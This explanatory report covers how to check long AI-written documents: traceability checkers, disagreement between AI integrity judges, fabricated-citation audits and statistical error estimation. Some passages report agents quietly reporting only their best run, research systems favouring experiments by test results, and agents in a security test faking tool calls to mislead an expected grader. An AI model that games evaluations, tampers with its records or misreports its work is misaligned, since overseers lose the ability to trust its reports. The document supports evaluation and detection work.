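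The checker certified 85 numbers, and the annotators considered 78 of them (92%) traceable. Precision was similar on papers not used to develop the method, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment, since the checker tests only where the number came from.

Because the checker is this cautious, it certified only about 23% of the reported results. In the sample from new papers, 57% of uncertified numbers were traceable, and in the development sample 72% were, so an evaluator who treated "not verified" as "false" would usually be wrong. The checker can miss a traceable number when a sentence contains so many numbers that the surrounding words fit none of them well, when a table holds dozens of similar results with almost identical labels, or when an unrelated log line scores higher than the correct entry.

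A language model can cover more of a paper. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune the checker, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. An evaluator could accept the numbers that pass both methods and have a person examine the rest.

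Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are. But in the labeled samples, the checker had found only 34% to 39% of the traceable numbers. It would have to find far more than that to certify 76% of an agent's numbers, nearly all correctly. It probably works better on GPT-6 Astra's files, perhaps because their labels are clearer, so the gap exaggerates the difference in accuracy.

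Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90% of the integrity judge's conditions, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The gap may exist because the judge had only two or three conditions per paper about tracing numbers and checked mainly headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable and others appeared in no file.

### A second integrity judge

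GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions and had also written the ones that did best. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and conditions. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and the reverse happened with one.

The doubling comes from a fairly small difference in leniency. The share of conditions that Claude marked as failed was 5.4 percentage points lower on average, but since one failure is enough to reject a paper, a small difference can change many verdicts. With 18 independent conditions, raising the chance of meeting each one from 90% to 95% would raise the pass rate from 15% to 40%.

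Claude was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, although with only 30 papers this could be chance. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so the original ranking doesn't seem to be just an OpenAI model favouring its own company. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain part of their disagreement. No experts have settled the disputed conditions, so we don't know which judge is more accurate. The 21 passes are best read as one strict judge's result.

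### Agents that report their best run

A paper can mislead even when every number in it can be traced to a run, because the agent chose which run to report. If the agent repeated the same run many times and reported only the best result, the method will look better than it is, just as the highest grade among 20 equally good documents overstates that document's quality.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found this behaviour in InnovationEval, a test published in October 2026. According to the summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their own records show they knew they were doing it. Once Epoch AI removed the selection that its rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

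Two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the newer version of The AI Scientist, give higher internal scores to experiments with strong test results. To measure how strong this preference is, Luo and colleagues gave the systems sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data (used to compare methods during development) and the test data. They then reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A system that followed normal practice would ignore the test results at this stage and choose as before.

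Before the reversal, The AI Scientist chose the candidate with the best training and validation results in 82% of 200 trials. Afterward it did so in 31.5%, and it chose the worst candidate in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory changed in the same direction, but by less. It chose the best candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%, and the worst in 10%, up from 1%. A paper from either system would show only the chosen candidate, so a reader would need the log to see how many others there were. Similarly, readers know the number of drafts behind The AI Scientist's workshop papers only because its developers published the counts.

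In *Into the Unknown*, submissions failed only 5% of the integrity judge's conditions on selective reporting, compared with 52% of those on agreement between paper and code. Selective reporting may have been uncommon in these papers, or harder to spot than a wrong number.

### What logs and code add for a reviewer

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the record helps in finding faults. They collected 200 research projects for each of four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the best results. Half the projects in each group had the fault. An automated judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper with its logs and code.

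| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects found | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms among sound projects | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the judge did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. This makes sense because the fault is in the code, and an author who doesn't know about the leak won't mention it in the paper. But the researchers had inserted some of these faults and edited the logs to match, which may have made them easier to find than real ones. The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the logs and how much from the code.

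Even with the full record, false alarms would be a serious problem in normal use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular fault. At these rates, the judge would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 without it, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. An editor could use the warnings to decide which papers to examine first, but not to reject papers.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found a similar benefit with newer models. They had eight combinations of model and agent software attempt 100 research tasks drawn from published science, and kept the files from all 800 runs. Experts labeled 50 runs using a list of 45 kinds of failure. An automated judge that could search all the files and execute the code found 80.7% of the failures the experts identified. A model that read only the transcript in a single pass found 63.5%.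 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was 0.75 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second.

Access to the files may not explain the whole difference, because the better judge also had detailed instructions and had to cite evidence for each failure. The experts had refined their list of failures on the same 50 runs, so agreement could be lower on new ones. Still, the transcript apparently wasn't enough, even though it contains much more than a finished paper does.

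Reviewers can't always trust the record either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Some agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

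## Errors found after documents were published

Errors found after a document has reached its readers show what authors, reviewers and clients miss in ordinary work, where nobody has planted the errors or knows how many there are. The best numbers are for references to papers that don't exist, because a program can search millions of documents for them.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues of 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that the team checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. That is about one reference in 24,000, but the rate rose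 steeply from mid-2024.

| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 1 in 458 (whole year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277 |

The number of papers with fabricated references is easy to confuse with the number of fabricated references. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* says that more than 4,000 papers cited non-existent research, but that figure is the number of references. One in 277 papers is about 36 per 10,000, so each affected paper in early 2026 had about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

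According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), 91% of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two. A spot check would usually miss them. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, an editor who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. In one surgical paper, however, 18 of the 30 references the investigators checked were fabricated.

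Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers. Topaz told a reporter that this is partly because reviews have longer reference lists (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). Individual references in reviews may therefore be no less reliable than those in other papers. The difference still matters because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews.

### How the audit identified fabricated references

The team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed catalogue assigns to each paper it lists. They then used automated filters to find mismatches. If a reference had the wrong identifier but matched a real paper, the team called it a reference error. They called a reference fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. A language model helped separate invented titles from abbreviated ones, and human reviewers checked the results.

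Topaz said false alarms were the hardest technical problem. A test that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms in this audit, more than twice the number of fabricated references it reported. He put the system's accuracy at 91%. The team estimated how many flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it had missed, so the 91% is probably the share of flagged references that were fabricated. In that case, roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms.

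The number of missed references could be much larger. The team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried a wrong one. The excluded references may therefore contain a higher share of fabrications than the ones the team checked.

### A preprint with a much higher estimate

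In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid judging individual references. They took 111 million references from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. A program searched for each reference's title in large databases and then in Google Scholar.

Some real references always fail such a search, for example because of unusual formatting. Zhao and colleagues used the failure rate before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. If 1% of references failed in 2021 and 1.3% fail now, they would estimate that AI invented 0.3% of references, without identifying which ones.

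By August 2025 the estimate had reached 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 1.91% on the social science server SSRN, and 0.39% on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 non-existent references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

The *Lancet* audit's rate is far lower. It checked about 39 references per paper, so its figure for the last quarter of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of references. The preprint's estimate for the same archive a few months earlier is about 20 times as high. The references that the audit excluded could explain part of the gap. So could the preprint's method, which would count anything else that made references harder to find after 2022 as AI invention. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because their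 program accepts misspelt titles and doesn't count false details such as a wrong author.

Both studies found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and that most affected papers have only a few non-existent references. Their estimates of the rate differ too much to quote either as the true figure.

### The evidence that AI is responsible

Neither team observed authors using AI. Topaz and colleagues rely mainly on timing. They note that chatbots spread in late 2022 and 2023, and that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. But a paper submitted soon after ChatGPT's release would have appeared by mid-2023, when the rate was still flat. The timing fits better if authors began taking references from chatbots about a year after the release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise may reflect newer tools that search for sources and write the citations themselves.

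They also found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing tend to have more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and that the same is true of individual papers. This evidence doesn't depend on timing and makes AI a more likely cause, although authors in a hurry might both use AI for their prose and copy references carelessly from elsewhere.

The *Lancet* paper also mentions deliberate misconduct, changes in indexing, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes two authors who appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gut bacteria and gene-editing diagnostics. Paper mills can use chatbots too, so both explanations may apply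 to the same paper. Topaz said the audit established that the problem exists but not what causes it.

### What screening and peer review let through

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Non-existent references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts, although moderators don't systematically check reference lists. But an estimated 78.8% of all non-existent references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. The highest-ranked tenth of biomedical journals had fewer non-existent references than the rest, but across the broad middle range, a journal's rank made no clear difference.

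In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (2026), Sabine Kleinert, an editor at *The Lancet*, told the same Chinese reporter that the journal's software flags references it can't find in databases. She added that current tools don't always recognise realistic AI-generated references, so editors and reviewers still have to investigate suspicious ones.

Topaz began the audit after an AI tool added a fabricated reference to a commentary he had asked it to polish. He studies AI and knew that chatbots invent sources, so he checked every reference, but he missed this one. It got through several rounds of review before an editor questioned it. Publishers have been slow to act on the papers in his audit, 98.4% of which had no correction or retraction when the team looked.

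### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero investigated the report's 45 references in June 2026. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and faulty citations, and its article promotes that software, so it had a commercial reason to find errors. But it published its verdict on every reference, so others can check its work.

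GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* concludes that only five of the 45 references accurately point to a real source. This doesn't mean that KPMG's report cited 40 imaginary sources. GPTZero matched 28 of them to real pages whose title, author or date the report had got wrong, and could not trace the other 12 because they were too vague. It also judged whether the 33 sources it had traced supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two lists gives this table:

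| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "Hallucination" (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In this report, the accuracy of a reference is a poor guide to whether the source supports the claim. The reference for the Swiss bank UBS has the correct title, but the article doesn't describe AI agents. The reference for the car maker Škoda has the wrong title and date, but the actual page supports the claim. A tool that checked only the references would have passed the UBS citation and flagged the Škoda one.

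Some of the unsupported claims are hard to explain as formatting mistakes. The report says that a Japanese railway company uses AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the source is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The source cited for the Dutch telecoms company KPN does mention "agents", but they are people. Other verdicts are debatable. GPTZero gave one source only partial credit because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor one, but that is a separate question from whether the source supports the claim.

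The best confirmation of errors in KPMG's report comes from organisations it describes. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that the claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. Unlike GPTZero, these organisations know what software they use and don't sell citation checkers.

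KPMG removed *Total Experience* and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. KPMG also said it expects staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". The statement doesn't say whether anyone did this for the report, so KPMG's decision to publish is the only check the report is known to have passed. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI use is unconfirmed. Several trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered the report in the seven months before the investigation.

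### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. According to GPTZero, he knew immediately that the book didn't exist. Fortune (2025) reports that Rudge alerted the media to the report, which was "full of fabricated references" and also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

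Deloitte reviewed the report and, according to the department, confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. A revised version appeared in early October. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the report's price, which was $290,000 according to Fortune. GPTZero puts the refund at 98,000 Australian dollars, well under half the price. GPTZero also checked the citations itself and found problems with more than 30 of the 141, including 19 that it considered hallucinated.

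The error got through whatever review Deloitte did, and the department then published the report. Either of them could have caught the error by searching for the book's title. Rudge noticed it without searching because he knew what his colleague had written.

Correcting a reference doesn't settle whether the conclusion it supported still holds. In November 2025 the Independent, a news outlet, found false citations in a health care report that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for a provincial government. Some were to made-up papers that the report had used to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Fortune (2025) quotes Deloitte as saying that it "firmly stands behind" the recommendations and is making "a small number of citation corrections". The recommendations may be sound, but readers need to know what evidence supports them without those papers.

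Readers can find some errors, such as contradictions, without looking anything up. EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty points in May 2026 after an investigation found invented references. According to AB magazine, the report's summary valued the whole market at over $200 billion and said customers had left 30% to 50% of that unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

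### Why known cases don't give an error rate

Non-existent references dominate these cases partly because they are easy to find and hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common, but no database can list them. To find one, an evaluator has to read both the citing document and the cited paper, and an author can often argue that the source loosely supports the claim. A wrong interpretation may have no citation to check. A report with a perfect reference list could therefore contain worse errors than those reported in the news.

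Finding these errors also depends on an outsider having a reason to look. Rudge knew the field, the Independent was pursuing a story, and GPTZero had a product to promote. GPTZero says it found the KPMG report through an automated search for documents with hallucinated citations, so the report is a selected example, like a developer's best demonstration, but selected for its errors. A firm's confidential report to a client may never reach anyone like Rudge. If more cases appear next year, the reason could be worse reports or more people searching for errors.

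Nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports are sound, so we can't work out what share is faulty from the exposed cases alone. Suppose outsiders expose 20 faulty reports, and these are only one in every 20 that exist. There would then be about 400 faulty reports. That would be 40% of the total if consultants had written 1,000 reports with AI, but 0.4% if they had written 100,000.

The *Lancet* audit has a known total, but that total includes papers written without AI. If AI supplied references for a tenth of the papers, and all the fabricated references were in those papers, about one in 28 of them would be affected, compared with one in 277 overall.

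### Why workers skip the check

There is little direct evidence on why people pass on AI output without checking it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content. According to Axios, the main reason was that no one was paying attention to the errors. This could mean that managers weren't looking for errors or that the workers themselves didn't notice any. Axios doesn't name the paper or describe its design, so the finding could come from an experiment, from observation at work, or from asking workers for their opinion.

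In a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). The company behind the survey sells an AI résumé builder. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people representative of the US population. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they check its output, for example against other websites. People may exaggerate how carefully they check, and neither survey tested whether they found the errors. In the experiments described earlier, even specialists who were checking carefully missed many errors.

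Skipping the check can also be in a worker's interest. Axios notes that checking can use up the time AI saves. Suppose a report takes three hours to check, and one in ten has a serious error. A worker who catches every serious error still spends an average of 30 hours checking for each one. If she doesn't check, the client may never notice an error, and her manager sees only that she works faster.

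The people who receive the work then have to check it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the next person instead of removing it. Some said that a polished draft makes this worse because its confident tone hides that nobody has checked the details. Others treated stock phrases and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed a document, but this sign is unreliable because a reviewer can check every fact without changing the phrasing.

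A warning label doesn't necessarily help. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who send AI-generated text with a request to verify it. One compared this to "subcontracting the work to ME". If ten people receive a long report with a warning label, all ten may repeat the same check, or each may assume that someone else has done it.

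## Planning and reporting a check of a long document

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to replace 100 diesel buses with electric ones. A consultant gives it a 50-page report, written by an AI agent, that recommends the purchase. The report contains 200 checkable claims, and the recommendation depends on 40 of them, such as the price of a bus and the life of its battery. This example, including the errors in the report, is hypothetical, but the methods for checking the report come from statistics, auditing and software inspection.

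### What to request first

Before the check, the evaluator should ask the consultant for the full document, the prompt, the number of attempts, a list of human edits, and the execution record. If the consultant refuses, the check still has some value, but the evaluator can conclude less from it.

| If the publisher withholds | A check can still show | It can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The full document | Whether the published passages are correct | The document's error rate, since even a poor report has some clean passages |
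| The prompt | Whether the claims are true | Whether the report answers the question, or which facts the user supplied |
| The number of attempts | This report's error rate | How accurate the system's next report is likely to be |
| The human edits | The accuracy of the finished text | How accurate the system is without help |
| The execution record | Whether outside sources support the claims | Whether the agent did the work it describes |

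The list of edits should include every intervention, even those the publisher considers irrelevant. In the App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues, people intervened five times, and the team classified four of these as unavoidable. One of the four came after the agent's software crashed, and the team says that not blaming the agent for it was a judgment call. Readers can disagree with that decision only because the team reported the crash.

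### Choosing the claims

The evaluator first writes down what counts as a claim and as an error. Here an error is a claim that the evidence contradicts, and she lists inconclusive claims separately. The software testing site DevelopSense objects to any estimate of how many bugs remain in a program, on the grounds that a bug is a difference between what someone perceives and what someone wants rather than a countable thing. Errors in reports also depend partly on judgment, even with a written definition, but the definition helps reviewers count the same things.

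Financial auditors face a similar choice of what to check. *Thematic review*, from the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, lists three options: examine every item, select specific items, or take a sample. *AS 2315*, the corresponding US standard from the PCAOB, defines sampling as testing fewer than all the items to evaluate the whole. The evaluator can combine these options by checking all 40 key claims and a random 40 of the other 160.

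Her reviewers find four wrong claims among the key ones and three in the random sample. The sample covers a quarter of the other 160 claims, so its three errors suggest about 12 among them. The estimate for the whole report is 4 + 12 = 16 wrong claims, or 8%.

She shouldn't pool the 80 checked claims, because key claims make up half of those but only a fifth of the report. If the reviewers had found 12 wrong key claims instead of four, pooling would give an error rate of 19% (15 of 80), while the correct estimate would be 12% (24 of 200).

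She numbers the claims and has a program pick 40 at random. If she expects errors to cluster, she can draw a few claims from every chapter.

*Right or Wrong?* (2016), a statistician's guide to checking reports full of numbers, advises reviewers to keep looking where they have already found errors. If the agent misread a table of maintenance costs, for example, the evaluator should check every claim based on that table. She should correct any errors she finds this way but must not multiply them by four, because she looked where errors were especially likely.

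### Correcting for missed errors

The experiments on human reviewers showed that even specialists miss many errors. To measure how many her reviewers miss, the evaluator plants errors in 20 of the 120 claims she isn't testing and mixes those 20 with the 80 she is testing. The reviewers find 14 of the 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. If they find real errors at the same rate, the 16 wrong claims are 70% of the true number, which is about 23 (16 / 0.7), or 11% of the report's claims.

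This calculation assumes that every flagged claim is wrong, so a second reviewer re-examines them and removes the false alarms. He should also get some unflagged claims, without being told which are which. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used human labels to test an automated judge, acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict and so biased people towards it. The planted errors must also go through this second review, because the reviewer may dismiss some real errors. The 14 should count only the planted errors that remain after both steps.

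If some false alarms remain, the evaluator needs a longer formula. Let e be the true error rate, d the detection rate, f the share of correct claims that reviewers flag, and r the share of all claims that they flag. Then

r = d × e + f × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If reviewers flag no correct claims, it reduces to r / d, the calculation above. But if they flag 5% of correct claims, the same flagged share of 8% implies about nine wrong claims instead of 23.

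With f at 10%, the formula gives a negative error rate, because the reviewers would be expected to flag more than 8% of a perfect report. Something similar happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where three of the four corrected results for one catalogue fell below zero. For that catalogue, the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labeled examples.

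The correction is also unstable when d − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends publishing d − f with the corrected result and warns against measuring it on one model's output and reusing it for another's. On a set of biology questions, one automated judge's d − f was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same measurement for two models reversed which seemed more accurate. The evaluator should therefore plant her errors in the report she is checking, or at least in reports by the same system.

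A detection rate of 70% may still be an overestimate. Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills proposed the method. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports critics' argument that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the errors planted in the bus report were easier to find than its real ones, the report contains more than 23 real errors.

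### How uncertain the estimate is

Twenty planted errors are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. If 14 of the 20 are detected, the exact 95% interval for the rate is about 46% to 88%. Dividing 16 by each end of that interval gives a range of about 18 to 35 wrong claims.

The random sample adds more uncertainty, because three errors among 40 claims are compatible with anywhere from four to 29 among the 160. When the evaluator combines both sources of uncertainty and allows for chance in which real errors the reviewers noticed, the plausible range is roughly 10 to 50 wrong claims, or 5% to 25% of the report. Even this wide range casts serious doubt on an advertised accuracy of 98%.

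To narrow the range, she should first check more real claims. If she checked 80 of the other 160 and found six errors, the range would shrink to roughly 13 to 40. Planting 100 errors instead of 20 would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula, for checks that use an automated judge, for an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample and the human-labeled test cases. In one example, where the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human-labeled cases.

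### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose the reviewers had checked 60 random claims and found no errors. The obvious estimate of 0% would be too optimistic, because a report with a few errors could easily produce a clean sample. To find an upper limit, the evaluator looks for the error rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

The solution is about 5%. For larger samples, the limit is about 3 / n, where n is the number of claims checked, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when reading studies of more than 30 patients that report no complications.

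A 200-claim report could therefore contain about ten wrong claims even if a sample of 60 is clean. If the reviewers detect only 70% of errors, the 60 claims count as 42 fully checked ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 7%. The lowest plausible detection rate, 46%, would raise it to 11%, but this combines two pessimistic assumptions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three partly because combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

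The rule applies to whatever unit the reviewers counted. Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that error-free pages and error-free sentences support different conclusions. If 5% of claims are wrong and a page has ten claims, about 40% of pages will contain an error. One of his readers adds that the opening sections of a book may have been edited more than the rest, so the first 20 pages are a poor substitute for 20 random ones.

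### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

An evaluator who doesn't want to plant errors can have two reviewers check the whole report without conferring. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, so her detection rate seems to be about 50%. Her 10 errors would then be half of a total of about 20. Together they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain undetected.

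Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derives the general formula for estimating how many errors two reviewers missed. If a document has M errors and the reviewers find each one with independent probabilities p and q, they should find about Mp and Mq errors, with Mpq in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives M. So if the reviewers found A and B errors, with C in common, the total is about AB / C and the number both missed is about (A − C)(B − C) / C. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that demographers also use the estimate, and that it is undefined when the reviewers have no errors in common.

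The estimate is usually too low, because some errors are easier to find than others and both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. Suppose a report has ten easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 11 errors, with about eight in common. The formula then gives a total of about 15, half the real number.

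Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on requirements documents inspected by NASA software professionals. One document was a 17-page specification for a cash machine with 29 known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and most of the estimates were too low. With four or five inspectors, the best methods, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error between 5% and 16%.

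One such method adds a larger allowance for errors that are hard to find. It squares the number of errors found by only one reviewer, divides that by twice the number found by both, and adds the result to the number of different errors found. For the bus report this gives 16 + 10² / (2 × 6), or about 24 errors instead of 20. In the worked example in *Right or Wrong?*, reviewers find 15 and 18 errors, with six in common. The simple formula gives 45 errors and the other method gives 64, with a 95% interval from 39 to 139. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends publishing an interval because a single number does not show this uncertainty.

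With only two reviewers, the evaluator should treat the simple estimate as a probable minimum. A small overlap between their findings is still a useful warning that many errors may remain unfound. In Cook's example, two software testers find 15 and 20 bugs with only three in common. That makes 32 different bugs, but the estimated total from the formula is 100. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few errors remain, especially if both reviewers are automated judges based on the same model, because they may also miss the same errors.

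### Checks that sampling can't replace

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that the recommendation is right, so the evaluator also traces it back to its evidence. According to the bus report, each electric bus saves $25,000 a year, so 100 buses save $30 million over 12 years. The buses cost $20 million more to buy, which leaves a net saving of $10 million. One of the four wrong key claims is that the batteries last 12 years, when the manufacturer expects eight. Replacing each battery once at $120,000 would cost $12 million and turn that saving into a $2 million loss. A random sample of 40 from all 200 claims would have had an 80% chance of missing this claim.

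To find omissions, she asks a transport engineer who hasn't seen the report to list what it should cover. The engineer's outline includes purchase prices, winter range, charging equipment and the cost of connecting the depot to the electricity grid. The report doesn't mention the grid connection. The engineer has to write the outline before reading the report, because someone who has read a well-organised report may unconsciously copy its structure, including its gaps.

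Next, someone recomputes the numbers that matter most. *Right or Wrong?* recommends that two programmers write the critical parts of an analysis separately and compare results, as some clinical trial protocols require. For the bus report, a second analyst could calculate the savings from the original price lists without looking at the agent's spreadsheet, since she might otherwise repeat the mistake about the battery.

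Simpler tests need only the text. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention one called GRIM, which finds averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. For example, if 20 passengers rate a bus with whole numbers from 1 to 5, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. Another test, statcheck, recalculates p-values, which scientists use to judge whether a result could be due to chance. Researchers ran it on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in around half of the papers. Neither test can detect a plausible number that belongs to a different experiment.

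### Weighting errors by consequence

The evaluator can make the estimate of 16 wrong claims more useful by sorting the errors by what would happen if the council relied on them. These numbers are before the correction for missed errors:

| If the council relied on the claim | Key claims | Estimate for the other 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would make the wrong decision | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It would put a wrong figure in its budget | 2 | 4 | 6 |
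| Nothing important would change | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The 4 in the middle row comes from one sampled claim, so the true number could be anywhere from one to about 18.

She could also weight the three kinds of error 10, 3 and 1, which would give the report 10 + 18 + 9 = 37 penalty points. But a report with 37 trivial errors would get the same total, and the council would much rather rely on that one. If she publishes a weighted score, she should publish the table with it.

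She can also use the consequences of errors to decide when to stop checking. At a 70% detection rate, the four errors found among the key claims suggest that nearly two more remain. Another round with the same detection rate would find 1.2 on average. At 25 minutes per claim and $100 an hour, that round would cost about $1,700, so it would be worthwhile if each missed error would cost the city more than about $1,400. The remaining errors are probably harder to find. If the round detected only 30% of them, the break-even cost would rise to about $3,300 per error, still far less than a $2 million loss. *Right or Wrong?* generalizes this calculation by letting both the detection rate and the cost of a missed error change from round to round.

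### A model disclosure statement

When Kapoor and colleagues surveyed published tests of agents on long tasks, they found that almost every one lacked something basic. Some didn't define what they were measuring, and others didn't document human help, release logs, or report costs together with results. A statement of about a page could supply this information for a long document. For the bus report, it might read:

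1. Document: This is the complete 50-page report as the council received it, with later corrections marked.
2. System and prompt: The attached file names the AI system and version and contains the full prompt and the two price lists we supplied.
3. Attempts: The system wrote four drafts at a total cost of $90. An editor chose this one for its clear organisation before anyone had checked the facts.
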